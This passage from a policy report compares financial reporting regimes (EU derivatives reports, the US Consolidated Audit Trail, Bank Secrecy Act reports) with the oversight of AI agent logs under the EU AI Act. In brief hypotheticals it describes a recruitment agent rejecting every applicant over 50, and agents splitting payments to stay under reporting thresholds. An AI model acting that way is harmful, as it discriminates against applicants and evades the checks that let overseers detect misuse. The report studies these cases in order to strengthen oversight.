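| Examined | Slow manual work in 2014, and little use of the separate commodity reports | Regular use, almost daily in a crisis |
| Able to lead to action | Doubtful at first, because staff could not identify large positions | Corrections by firms and changes to rules, but few penalties |

Regulators in the United States and Europe had the records long before they could rely on them. European regulators have the advantage of knowing roughly how bad their data is, because both parties report each trade and the two reports can be compared. This comparison produced the 40% success rate that made double reporting, which is expensive, look wasteful. When only one party reports, a wrong end date can stay in the database for years because there is no second report to contradict it.

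### Where the comparison with agents fails

Derivatives are an easier case than agents, partly because their records consist largely of numbers, dates and codes from fixed lists. An agent's tool call can contain almost anything, including a paragraph of instructions. Suppose Keller's purchasing agent logs the task it handed over as "Pay €640 to supplier 17", and the payment agent logs it as "Settle projector invoice". A program cannot confirm by comparing fields that the two entries describe the same task. Somebody would have to define standard fields for the amount and the recipient, and then do the same for every other kind of action an agent can take.

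The other difference is that a derivative has two parties with separate systems and opposing interests. Some agent actions, such as payments and credit checks, also leave a record with an outside party. But when a recruitment agent ranks an applicant, only the employer's side has a record of the ranking, and the applicant knows at most the outcome. Records from two agents are not necessarily independent either. If the purchasing and payment agents run on the same software, a fault in that software could put the same wrong amount in both logs, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

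Corrections may also come too late for agent logs. A swap can stay open for years, so correcting its report is useful long after the first filing, whereas an agent may finish its work in minutes. ESMA measured the results of its follow-up after a year, but the AI Act allows most companies to delete logs after six months. A similar exercise could improve a company's future logs, but the company might delete the faulty ones before the exercise ended.

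ESMA could also identify the 86 firms because it had everyone's reports. Without a reporting duty, an authority under the AI Act would first have to request samples from many providers.

Agent records should be easier to pair than swap reports in one respect, because software can create an identifier automatically when one agent calls another and pass it along with the task, as with the parent number in the projector log. The two parties to a swap have to agree on who creates the trade identifier, and disagreements over this were one reason that pairing failed. If most companies build their agents with a few popular tools, the makers of those tools could also agree on a common format faster than 70 swap dealers did.

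They would still have to agree on what counts as one event. If a payment succeeds on the third attempt, the payment agent's log might show three events where the purchasing agent's log shows one. Both logs would be accurate, but an auditor comparing the totals would have to work out whether the two extra events were retries or unauthorised payments.

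## The Consolidated Audit Trail for US share and options trading

In the United States, an order to buy shares can pass through several companies in a fraction of a second, and each records it under its own number. The Consolidated Audit Trail is a central database that joins those records into one history of the order. It received 154 trillion events in 2024, more than 10,000 times as many as EU firms reported under EMIR in 2025. There is also some evidence of how often regulators open its files.

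### Why the SEC wanted a single record

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US share and options markets. Before the trail existed, its staff had to piece together an order's history from several sources. FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves, ran an audit trail for shares, and a group of options exchanges ran one for options. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes merging such sources as slow and prone to error. Some of them shared no field that could identify the same order.

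In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC published preliminary findings on 18 May (cited in Crenshaw, 2023). Eight days later, the SEC proposed a single audit trail for all the markets.

The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and told the exchanges and FINRA to design the system together. It approved their plan in 2016, and brokers began reporting in stages from 2020. The exchanges and FINRA declared the trail complete on 15 July 2024, 14 years after the proposal. They own it jointly through CAT LLC, and a subsidiary of FINRA runs it.

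### How the trail follows an order

Suppose an investor named Lund asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares. The broker sends the order to an exchange, which finds a seller for 600 of them, and Lund then cancels the rest. In simplified form, the trail would receive these reports:

| Time | Reported by | Event | Reporter's own number | Routing number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.010 | Broker | Receives order for 1,000 shares | A-7 | |
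| 10:00:00.015 | Broker | Sends order to exchange | A-7 | R-31 |
| 10:00:00.016 | Exchange | Receives order from broker | X-902 | R-31 |
| 10:00:00.016 | Exchange | Executes 600 shares | X-902 | |
| 10:00:04.200 | Exchange | Cancels 400 shares | X-902 | |

The number A-7 links the broker's two reports, and X-902 links the exchange's three. R-31 appears in a report from each, so it connects the two groups. The trail then gives all five events one new number, which a regulator can use to retrieve the whole history. The SEC calls this a daisy chain. If the exchange recorded R-13 by mistake, the trail would contain an order sent by the broker with no record of its arrival, and a seemingly separate order at the exchange with no record of its origin.

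The trail's operator looks for such breaks every day. Firms must report by 8 a.m. on the day after the trade, and the operator returns the first errors by noon. Firms have until the third day to correct them, and regulators get the corrected, linked data by the sixth. This cycle is much faster than ESMA's follow-up on derivatives reports, which ESMA measured after a year. FINRA shut down its older audit trail in September 2021, after finding that the new one met certain standards of accuracy and reliability. The SEC still asked in 2026 whether the trail should have to meet a specified error rate.

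The audit trail still lacks some links between orders. A broker may combine several customers' orders into one larger order, and if its systems do not directly connect the larger order to the original ones, it does not have to report the link until 2028. Agents could create the same gap. If Keller's purchasing agent combined ten employees' requests into one purchase, a log with room for only one parent number could not link the purchase to all ten requests.

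Standing instructions are another gap. For example, a broker can set up its connection to an exchange so that the exchange never passes the broker's orders on to another market. The instruction applies to every order but does not appear in the order message, and brokers often don't record it. In January 2026 the SEC stopped requiring senders to report these settings, although recipients of orders still must. Similarly, a spending limit that a company sets once in an agent's harness would be missing from a log that records only messages.

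Still, the trail shows that machine-made records can be linked across competing companies on a very large scale. The 2024 total averages about 610 billion events a day, assuming 252 trading days. The method works because every reporter uses the same short list of events, such as receiving, routing, changing, executing and cancelling an order. There is not yet an agreed list of this kind for agents.

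### Ten times the expected volume

The plan the SEC approved in 2016 assumed 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. The trail took in 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024.

Much of this volume came from options market makers, firms that publish and constantly revise the prices at which they will buy and sell. Most of these quotes never lead to a trade. CAT LLC (2024) put them at an average of about 214 billion events a day, or 54 trillion a year, which was probably more than a third of all events.

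Costs grew too, though less than volume:

| | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| SEC estimate, 2016 | $55.8 million |
| First budget for 2025 | Over $248 million |
| Budget for 2025 after the last revision | About $188 million |
| Budget for 2026 | About $156 million |

The first 2025 budget is about $1.60 per million events at the 2024 volume. The original plan implied about $3.80, if its "records" are comparable with events. The trail therefore cost less per event than expected, and the overrun came from having more events than planned. These figures exclude what brokers and exchanges spend preparing their own reports.

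Under the current funding rules, the exchanges and FINRA pay a third of the cost and brokers pay the other two thirds. Brokers have no vote on the committee that runs the trail. The SEC is the main user of the data and decides what the trail must hold, but it pays nothing, so it had little financial reason to ask whether it needed 54 trillion quotes a year. An authority that demands more fields in a company's agent logs would likewise have little financial reason to ask whether it needed them.

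### How often regulators open the files

The best evidence of how much regulators use the trail is a July 2024 letter from CAT LLC to the SEC, sent while CAT LLC was seeking permission to cut costs. Amazon's cloud service stores the trail's files and moves unread ones to cheaper storage. A new file starts in a tier for frequent access. If no regulator reads it for 30 days, it moves to a second tier, and after 90 days unread it moves to an archive tier. If a regulator opens a file, it returns to the first tier. CAT LLC reported that the files were spread across the three tiers in a ratio of 1:1:8, so about 80% of them had gone unread by regulators for at least 90 days.

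Regulators may have read those files before they were archived. Even if a surveillance program scanned every file on the day it arrived, all of them would still go to the archive three months later.

The ratio suggests that regulators were returning to some older files. Suppose the trail held four years of data, with the same amount arriving each day, and nobody opened a file after its first day. The first tier would hold the latest 30 days (about 2% of the data), the second the 60 days before that (about 4%), and the archive the rest (about 94%). The actual shares were 10%, 10% and 80%. Rising volume and short-lived copies could explain part of the difference, but rereading probably explains some of it too.

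In another respect, the tiers overstate use. They track whole files, so when a regulator opens one to find a single order, every record in it counts as recently used. They also do not show whether a person ever looked at the results.

The operator produces interim versions of each day's records while it is still linking and correcting them. CAT LLC also reported that in four years of operation it had seen no regulator use these interim versions or the raw submissions once they were more than 15 days old. By then a corrected final version existed, so an investigator would have had little reason to use the earlier ones. Moving this data to cheaper storage would save only about $1 million a year.

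The market makers' quotes matter more, because processing them less thoroughly would save about $20 million a year. CAT LLC wrote that regulators "very rarely accessed" them. In a survey of the exchanges and FINRA, only one respondent had used any of the three extra fields the operator calculated for each quote. The plan was to keep the quotes but remove them from DIVER, one of the trail's search tools, where they cost about $2.8 million a year. Regulators could still reach them through two other tools.

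CAT LLC gave no query counts for DIVER or the other tools, so "very rarely" could mean once a month or once a year. It also had a clear financial interest in that claim, because its owners and the brokers pay for the trail and the proposals would save them $23 million a year. The exchanges' regulatory staff said they could work without the features, but their employers would save money. The SEC, which had its own access to the system and could have challenged the claims, nevertheless approved the changes in December 2024.

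Outsiders have little other information about how regulators use the audit trail. Access rates are available for US reports on cash transactions, but not for the audit trail. In its 2026 review, the SEC asked whether to publish the number of regulatory users and their purposes.

Any company that keeps agent logs in similar cloud storage could easily produce figures like CAT LLC's. An authority could ask a deployer what share of its logs anyone had opened within 90 days. The deployer could inflate the figure with a script that opens every file, so the authority should also ask who opened the logs and what they did as a result. It would have to ask early, because the AI Act lets most companies delete logs after six months.

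### What the trail is used for

The clearest use of the trail is detecting market manipulation. In spoofing, a trader places orders without intending to complete them, so that others see apparent demand and move the price. The trader then cancels the orders and profits from a real trade on the other side. A record of completed trades would show only the real trade, while the trail also includes the cancelled orders, even those sent to other exchanges. The SEC reports that regulators use this data to investigate spoofing and a related practice called layering. The SEC names no cases, so it is hard to judge how many investigations depended on the trail.

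A July 2025 letter to the SEC from the New York Stock Exchange is more specific evidence that regulators need at least part of the system. The exchange's general counsel wrote that the exchange's markets needed the number identifying each customer across brokers to meet their regulatory duties. The general counsel also argued that removing the number would raise costs for exchanges and brokers, so the exchange also had a financial reason to keep it.

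FINRA's decision to retire its older audit trail also suggests that the new trail is in routine use, because it is now the only source that follows orders across markets. A surveillance program may need to scan billions of ordinary orders to find a few suspicious ones, so the share of records that lead to nothing is a poor measure of the trail's value. It would be better to count how many alerts led to an inquiry and how many inquiries led to a penalty or a changed rule.

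### Removing names and old records

The original plan would have put social security numbers, names, addresses and trading histories in one place. Critics feared hackers and government surveillance. The American Securities Association, a trade group that opposes the trail, argued that collecting personal information violated the constitutional right to privacy.

The SEC stopped requiring this information in stages. In 2020 it dropped social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it dropped the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals. In January 2026 it extended the 2025 change to foreign individuals and to companies, and allowed the trail's owners to delete what they had already collected.

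Regulators can still follow one customer across several brokers. Each broker converts a customer's social security number into a substitute value and sends only that value to a separate, secured part of the trail, which converts it again into a customer number. If Lund trades through three brokers, all three sets of orders carry the same customer number, although nobody can read Lund's name from it. The method is less reliable for foreign customers, who may give different brokers different identity documents and so receive several numbers.

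A staff number for the credit officer in Rivera's log would work the same way. An auditor could see that one officer had confirmed 400 refusals in an hour, and would need the officer's name only when there was something to ask about.

The SEC also shortened the trail's memory. Under changes it approved in March 2026, the owners may delete:

- all data after three years, where relief granted in 2025 had allowed deletion after five;
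- market makers' options quotes after six months;
- interim versions after 15 days.

The SEC had already relaxed the deadlines for linking events and the duty to reprocess late records in September 2025. This helped reduce the budget, and the trail's owners expect the 2026 changes to save more. The shorter retention periods probably have little effect on routine surveillance, which uses recent data, but the trail may no longer hold the records needed to investigate a fraud discovered after four years.

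According to CAT LLC's letter, the operator was producing a provisional version of each order's number every day, at a daily cost of $8,000–10,000, for the SEC to use before the final links were ready. Producing it only when the SEC asked would cost $10,000–12,000 each time. On those figures, supply on request is cheaper unless the SEC needs the data on more than about four trading days in five. But it is also slower, as CAT LLC estimated that restoring one day of archived data might take up to 24 hours, and a year of it several days.

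### Asking brokers instead

The older alternative to the trail is to leave records with brokers and ask for them when needed. For decades the SEC sent brokers paper questionnaires called blue sheets for their colour. An electronic version replaced them in the late 1980s and is still in use. When a regulator sends a request, the broker has 10 business days to return its customers' trades, names, addresses and tax numbers in a standard format.

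The two systems meet the six conditions in different ways:

| Condition | Consolidated Audit Trail | Electronic blue sheets |
|---|---|---|
| Captured | Orders, routes, changes, cancellations and trades in shares and options | Completed trades only, but including bonds |
| Accurate and complete | Daily checks, and two reports of most transfers between firms | Depends on each broker's answer |
| Linkable | One number per order and one per customer | By name or tax number, but without the trail's identifiers |
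| Obtainable | Regulators search it directly, for up to three years back | On request, with some records going back six years |
| Examined | Automated surveillance is possible, but usage figures are scarce | Somebody has asked for the records, so probably yes |
| Able to lead to action | Regulators must get the customer's name elsewhere | The answer includes the name |

Blue sheets avoid most of the cost and privacy risk of a central database, and someone is waiting to read nearly every record that a broker sends. But a regulator must already suspect something and know which brokers to ask. Because the requests cover completed trades, they would not reveal a spoofer's cancelled orders. If a trader used eight brokers and the regulator knew of only two, the other six would never receive a request.

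Regulators now need both the trail and blue sheets. Suppose the trail shows that customer 5512 placed and cancelled thousands of orders through three brokers. The regulator finds the account identifier that each broker uses for that customer and then has to contact each broker for the name. Blue sheets cannot automate this because their format has no field for those identifiers. Brokers and the SEC favour a new request system that would accept them. In 2016 the SEC expected the trail to eventually make blue sheets largely redundant, but removing personal data from the trail has made regulators more dependent on them.

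Under the AI Act, companies keep the agent logs and an authority asks for them, much as with blue sheets. But blue sheets have had a standard electronic format for more than 30 years, and every broker knows what it must send and by when. The AI Act sets no format for the logs. A standard request form would cost far less than a central database and would let an authority compare the logs of twenty recruitment agents without building software for each.

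The trail also suggests that central collection of agent records is most valuable when misconduct is visible only across several companies, as when an operator's agents test stolen card numbers at hundreds of shops. A wrongly refused loan involves one lender and an applicant who knows about the refusal, so asking the lender for its records would usually be enough. Even in the card-testing case, an authority might need to collect only the time, type and parties of each action, and could request the details later.

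### The 2026 review

SEC chairman Paul Atkins ordered a review of the trail in May 2025. According to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC to Review Trade Data Collection* (2025), he said the trail "has quite an appetite for data and computer power" and that investors ultimately paid for it. In April 2026 the SEC invited comments on questions including whether to abolish the trail.

It received hundreds of replies. In *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, Atkins (2026) said one theme was that investors and firms wanted the SEC to take more responsibility for managing and funding the trail. SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, urged the SEC in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* to pay for the trail from its own budget, which Congress approves. FINRA, the trading firm Citadel and the exchange groups Nasdaq and Cboe also supported public funding, according to Legis1's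 *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). All of them would save money, so their support was predictable. Morton (2026), a retail investor, wanted a stronger trail that reported in real time and named the firms that made errors.

In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the trail and pay for it with money from Congress. Firms would send the SEC substantially the same data as now. They would have to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, because a regulator cannot put events from different companies in order if their clocks differ. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and Atkins expects the transition to last until late 2027.

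The proposal would make the SEC, the trail's main reader, responsible for its cost. The SEC would then have a reason to stop collecting data that its staff never open, and would have to justify the rest to Congress. But it might cut too much, because deleting old records saves money in the next budget, while the loss may go unnoticed until investigators need to reconstruct another flash crash.

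## Reports on cash and suspicious transactions in the United States

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks, casinos and other businesses to report certain cash and suspicious transactions to the US government. These reports are a useful comparison for AI agent logs because auditors have measured how often anyone uses them. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, collects the reports and lets police, tax investigators and regulators search them. It receives about 88,000 records a day, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026).

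### Two kinds of report

A bank must file a currency transaction report, or cash report, whenever a customer pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in a day. A suspicious activity report instead depends on the bank's judgement, because the bank must file one when it suspects that a transaction above a lower limit, usually $5,000, involves a crime.

Suppose a café owner named Marlow deposits $12,000 of weekend takings. The bank must file a cash report even if it has no doubts about Marlow. If Marlow instead deposits $9,000 on each of three days, no cash report is due. But a bank employee who thinks Marlow is splitting the money to avoid a cash report must file a suspicious activity report. Splitting deposits for this purpose, called structuring, is a federal crime.

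FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* counts 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports for the year to September 2025. Anyone designing a reporting duty for agents would face the same choice between a fixed threshold and a duty to report anything suspicious. Software can easily apply a threshold such as "report every payment over €500", but an agent can avoid it by splitting its orders. A duty to report anything suspicious is harder to avoid, but it works only if somebody notices the suspicious activity.

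### How an old threshold filled the archive

The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. The equivalent in 2023 would have been about $72,880, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The rule once applied to unusually large sums, but it now covers the ordinary takings of restaurants, grocery shops and petrol stations.

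Banks and other businesses filed 12.9 million cash reports in fiscal 2002 and 20.9 million in 2023. Inflation was probably not the only cause of the increase, since bank software has also become better than tellers at adding up a customer's separate deposits. But GAO calculates that adjusting the reporting threshold for inflation would have cut filings by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

The form has also grown, to 57 fields. FinCEN added gender and an industry code after investigators said these details would help their searches. When GAO later surveyed the agencies that use the reports, about 60% rarely or never used the gender field, and about 75% rarely or never used the industry code.

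The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold. One bill would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years (Office of Sen. Kennedy, *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape*, 2025). In 2026, supporters also tried to add a $30,000 threshold to the annual defence bill (America's Credit Unions, *Supporting CTR/SAR modernizations, MBL relief in House NDAA*).

However, the amount of cash is a poor guide to which reports investigators will want. In 2023 they opened 3.4% of the reports on sums above $50,000 and 2.2% of those on smaller sums. A $20,000 threshold would have cut that year's filings by 65%, but more than half of the reports investigators opened were for $20,000 or less. The type of business filing the report was a better guide. Investigators opened nearly 10% of recent reports from money services businesses, such as money transmitters, but under 3% of those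 from banks. GAO recommended that FinCEN study such patterns before deciding which reports to stop collecting.

### How many reports investigators open

GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's search portal to open about 9 million (5.4%) of the roughly 167 million cash reports filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. They had opened 7.6% of the 2014 reports, which had been available the longest.

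Some large federal agencies also copy the whole database into their own systems, and the portal figure doesn't count reports opened there. GAO combined the available data from both sources for 2023 and found that agencies had opened about 4 million of the 167 million reports that year, or less than 3%. The share opened across all systems over the ten years is unknown, but it is almost certainly above 5.4%.

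These figures measure access rather than reading. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once, and each counts as accessed even if nobody looks at it. An investigator can also read details on the search results page without opening the report, and the portal records no access. Agencies accessed 52% of the reports that named more than 50 people or businesses, probably because those reports contained more names that a search could match. Some investigators told GAO that such reports were hard to interpret.

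GAO also surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to the database, and 197 (60%) replied. From the replies, it estimates that 96% of agencies used cash reports between January 2021 and January 2024, even though most of the reports in the database have not been opened. It also estimates that 91% considered cash reports important. About 47% searched them as standard practice in every investigation or prosecution.

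The agencies had little reason to criticise a source that costs them almost nothing, so their answers about alternatives are more revealing. An estimated 90% could have used suspicious activity reports instead of cash reports, and 64% could have done so about as efficiently. This suggests cash reports often save time but are less often essential.

### Starting a case and supporting one

The most detailed figures on results come from the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. They searched Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) data in 94% of their cases in fiscal 2025, according to the IRS's *BSA Metrics FY25* (2026). In 79.7% of the investigations they opened that year, the primary subject was linked to a suspicious activity report, and in 66.8% the primary subject was linked to a cash report.

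Far fewer investigations began with a report, only 11.7% according to the same document. Of those, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report (about 104 of every 1,000 new investigations) and 9.2% with a cash report (about 11 of every 1,000).

Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, a critique for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, misreads these percentages, treating 11.7% as the share begun by suspicious activity reports alone and 9.2% as the share begun by cash reports. Anthony estimates that the IRS opened about 2,631 investigations and that reports started 275 of them. That number fits suspicious activity reports alone, and the total for all reports would be about 308. The correction barely affects Anthony's main point, which is that millions of reports start very few IRS cases. But the 275 figure leaves out cases at other agencies. Hundreds of them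 search the same data, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) does not publish how many of its cases began with a report.

A report can start a case by revealing something investigators did not know to look for, or support one once they have a suspect, for example by identifying another bank account. The IRS's own figures suggest that reports support cases much more often than they start them. However, Guy Ficco, the head of IRS criminal investigation, called the data "often the first signal that something isn't right" in a statement from the IRS (2026).

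They also overstate how often reports provide support. If Marlow's café deposits $12,000 in cash every week, the bank will file about 50 reports a year. If the IRS later investigates Marlow for unpaid payroll tax, the case counts as linked to cash reports even if no investigator learned anything from them. The IRS does not say how many comparable people outside its investigations also have reports. ABA Banking Journal's *Bank Secrecy Act filings used in most IRS-CI financial crime investigations* (2026) credits the filings with a 98% conviction rate, but does not give the rate for cases without filings, which readers would need to tell whether the filings made a difference.

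Overseers of AI agents could make the same mistake. A company might report that its staff consulted the logs in 94% of incidents, even though customer complaints had already revealed most of them. It should separately record how many incidents it discovered through the logs.

### Why banks file too many reports

Banks and other businesses filed a record 4.1 million suspicious activity reports in calendar 2025, 8% more than the year before, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025*. FinCEN's figure for fiscal 2025 is 4.8 million. The fiscal year starts only three months before the calendar year, which is too little to explain the gap, so the two counts probably use different methods.

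Part of the volume may come from defensive filing, in which a bank reports a transaction mainly to protect itself. Suppose a compliance officer is unsure about a transfer. A report costs $200 in staff time. Without one, there is a 1 in 20,000 chance that the transfer turns out to be criminal and the bank pays a $10 million penalty. The expected penalty is $500, so the bank files, although the report will almost certainly be useless.

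FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025 for violations of all kinds. EU fines for faulty derivatives reports are tiny by comparison. Heavy penalties make banks less likely to fail to report, but they also encourage banks to report too much unless unnecessary reports have a cost too.

The record total doesn't prove that defensive filing is increasing, because crime may be increasing too. Reports of cyber incidents, for instance, rose by 30% in 2025. The evidence of defensive filing is more direct for cash reports. Banks can exempt some low-risk customers, but representatives of large and regional banks told GAO that they rarely do, because an exemption takes more work and carries more legal risk than filing the reports.

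Excess reports may also harm investigations by delaying the review of time-sensitive evidence, according to Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, which notes that FinCEN has cautioned banks against flooding the system with reports. False alarms from AI reviewers could burden a company's staff in the same way.

Banks might file fewer useless reports if they knew which ones had helped, but the authorities seldom know this. American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says* describes a 2022 GAO finding that agencies largely do not collect data on their use of the reports, so FinCEN cannot give banks comprehensive feedback. In the later survey, only about 13% of agencies tracked their use of cash reports. FinCEN has figures on how often the reports are accessed, but it relies on user surveys and other measures to judge whether they are useful. About 1,400 people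 answered its 2025 survey, and around 90% gave favourable answers to most questions. FinCEN warns, however, that low response rates may limit the value of the results.

The derivatives data improved after authorities contacted individual firms about specific faults. Banks get advice on general threats, and the IRS (2025) announced a programme to share more information with them. But a bank that files 10,000 reports still usually cannot find out which few were useful.

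### The reports against the six conditions

| Condition | Cash reports | Suspicious activity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Captured | Cash above a fixed amount, apart from exempt customers | Only what the filer notices and suspects |
| Accurate and complete | Investigators often trust the identity details, but GAO gives no error rate | Depends on the filer's judgement |
| Linkable | By name, account and identification number | By the same details |
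| Obtainable | More than 460 agencies can search them directly | The same agencies |
| Examined | 5.4% opened through the portal in ten years | No comparable rate, but probably much higher |
| Able to lead to action | Started about 1% of IRS criminal investigations in 2025 | Started about 10% |

The judgement about how many suspicious activity reports investigators examine is based on reports of structuring. Filers recorded more than 900,000 instances a year, and agencies opened such reports through the portal more than 450,000 times a year. One report can list several instances, and investigators can open it repeatedly, so these numbers can't be used to calculate the share of reports that were read. But they suggest that investigators use these reports much more than cash reports, probably in large part because a person has already selected them.

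### When a rarely read archive is worth keeping

An archive can be useful even if few of its records are ever read. Suppose police begin to investigate Marlow for laundering drug money. They search the name and find a cash report from four years earlier that lists an account at a second bank. Nobody could have known when it was filed that this report would matter. The search also covered millions of reports on other people, which the police did not need to open. The same reasoning applies to the unread trading data in the Consolidated Audit Trail.

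Cash reports can also be useful before anyone opens them. Investigators told GAO that criminals change their behaviour to avoid the reports, for example by splitting deposits, and that these changes make the criminals easier to catch. An access rate cannot measure this effect.

Old records matter too. In 2023 investigators opened about a quarter as many reports from 2014 as from 2022.

This argument would justify keeping almost any record, so it has to be weighed against the costs. FinCEN's estimates imply that a cash report costs the filer about $3.40. Several banks told GAO that each report costs them between $10 and $81. At 21.5 million reports a year, the total would be between $73 million and $1.7 billion. Anthony cites an industry estimate of $59 billion a year, but that covers compliance with the whole regime. Much of the cost of a cash report is staff time spent collecting identity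 details and checking the form. Agents write their logs automatically, so cost is a weaker objection to keeping them.

Privacy is a stronger objection to these reports. As of 2019, FinCEN had given complete copies of its data to 11 agencies, where about 35,000 people could use them. The Treasury Office of Inspector General found that FinCEN had neither documented why it began providing the copies nor checked whether each agency still needed one. FinCEN accepted the findings and now plans to reassess each agency's access every five years. People also cannot correct a suspicious activity report about themselves, because banks must keep it secret. Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* (2026) explains that a suspect who learned of a report might destroy evidence or move the money.

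Anthony argues that if reports mostly help after investigators have noticed a crime, the government should get a warrant for the records instead. But investigators may not know which bank has them. FinCEN partly solves this problem for suspected money laundering and terrorism by sending a suspect's name to thousands of financial institutions, each of which checks its own records. In fiscal 2025 it sent out the names of 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses, about nine per subject. In GAO's survey, an estimated 66% of agencies could have used this method instead of cash reports, but only 25% could have done so with similar efficiency.

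An authority could use the same method for agents. If a tool turned out to be compromised, the authority could send the tool's identifier to every deployer and ask which agents had used it, without collecting everyone's logs. Deployers would need to use common identifiers and keep their logs long enough.

The most serious objection to relying on an archive is that it may do nothing about ongoing harm. Investigators usually search the cash reports once they have a name, which may be years after the crime began. FinCEN handles some ongoing fraud through a separate programme, in which law enforcement passes on reports of recent thefts and foreign authorities try to freeze the money. In fiscal 2025 the programme received reports of $362.6 million in stolen funds, and its partners froze half of that amount.

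Agents can cause harm much faster than most money launderers, and OpenAI's stored records did not alert the company to the Hugging Face attack while it was happening. An operator with a searchable archive therefore also needs alerts for the few events that need an immediate response, such as an agent using an unfamiliar account or retrying a payment that a spending rule blocked.

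## Who would read the logs: authorities, auditors and courts

More than 460 US agencies can search FinCEN's reports whenever they choose. Under the EU AI Act, companies will keep the logs, and an authority will see them only if it asks. Whether the logs are read therefore depends partly on whether these authorities exist and have staff who can analyse them. Companies' own staff, auditors and courts may also read logs, but with different rights and for different reasons.

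### The EU's authorities

Each EU country had until 2 August 2025 to name two kinds of authority. Notifying authorities approve the organisations that certify high-risk systems before sale. Market surveillance authorities check systems already on the market, so they are more likely to request logs.

Many countries missed the deadline. In March 2026 the European Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). By June, nine countries had named both kinds of authority, twelve had named one or taken other steps, and six had named none, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks the Act. The Commission can open infringement proceedings against a country that fails to name a market surveillance authority.

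*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, a note by the law firm CMS, by contrast describes the countries as having complied and puts the number of notified authorities at around 2,000. The two counts probably measure different things. CMS expects the final list to include existing bodies such as data protection authorities and financial regulators, and a country can have dozens of these without having decided which will enforce the AI Act.

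Neither count is a good measure of capacity, because an authority with one part-time lawyer counts as much as one with a team of engineers. Ireland, among the first countries to prepare, named some 15 authorities, according to Euronews (2025). One advantage is that a regulator who already knows an industry will judge the agents used in it. But each of the 15 will need somebody who can analyse an agent's log, unless they share a technical team.

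The 2026 amendment gave some of the work to the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, the Office has had exclusive competence over certain systems. These are mainly systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own developer or a company in the same group. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* adds systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. It also lists exceptions, including regulated products, financial institutions, law enforcement, border management, the courts and some other Annex III uses. In practice, the division might look like this:

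| Agent | Authority likely to request its logs |
|---|---|
| Recruitment agent that a software firm built on another company's model | National market surveillance authority |
| Exam-marking agent from the company that developed its model | AI Office, unless an exception covers this use |
| Loan-scoring agent at a bank | National financial supervisor |
| Agent that controls a lift | National product safety authority |
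| Recruitment agent at an EU institution | European Data Protection Supervisor |

This division happens to help the AI Office. The developer of a hosted model holds the raw reasoning text, so when the developer also provides the agent, the Office can ask one company for both the action log and the reasoning. But a national authority that writes to a small software firm may find that the firm received only a summary of the reasoning.

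The European Parliament's summary of the amendment promises the Office "adequate human, financial and technical resources", which does not commit the Commission to a specific number of posts. When the Commission set up the Office in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff, who also had to supervise general-purpose models and work on AI policy. The amendment has since added to their duties.

### Requesting a log after an incident

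Suppose it is 2028 and the logging duties apply. On 10 January an employer's recruitment agent rejects an applicant named Nowak, who is 56. A software firm built the agent on another company's language model. On 20 June a personnel officer notices that the agent has invited 60 of the year's 2,000 applicants to interview. None of those invited was over 50, although 400 of the applicants were.

This is very unlikely to be chance. If age made no difference, each invitation would have an 80% chance of going to a younger applicant, and the chance of all 60 going to younger applicants would be about 0.8⁶⁰, or 1 in 650,000. The officer needed only the outcomes to find this pattern, and the log is useful for finding out what the agent did to produce it.

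Age discrimination in hiring breaks EU law, and the Act treats a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident. The employer must stop using the agent and inform the provider and the authority. The provider then has up to 15 days to report, in this case until 5 July. Nowak could have complained to the authority months earlier, but would first have had to suspect that something was wrong with an ordinary rejection.

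The national market surveillance authority has jurisdiction because different companies made the model and the agent. The country's equality body may also take an interest, and such bodies can obtain documents that companies keep under the Act. All 27 countries had named their fundamental rights bodies by June 2026, so in some countries the equality body may be better prepared than the authority leading the case.

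On 14 July the authority sends the provider a reasoned request for its logs. It can also get the employer's logs under the EU's general market surveillance rules, which allow it to demand documents in any format and inspect premises without warning. Since the Act does not prescribe a format, the provider might send a database export with field names that only its engineers understand, and the employer might send 3,000 pages of PDF.

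On 20 August 2026 the US state of Alabama ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the Hugging Face attack within 25 days. The Office of the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) asks for most electronic documents as single-page images, labelled with details such as the sender, the recipient and anyone who received a blind copy. These labels suit emails, but none of them cover an agent's session, its tool calls or the task that started it.

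The 1,300 or so transcripts from that attack would fill nearly two million page images, at 750,000 words per transcript and 500 words per page. But the subpoena makes an exception for databases, which OpenAI must supply in their original format with any keys and instructions needed to review them. An EU authority would benefit from copying that clause.

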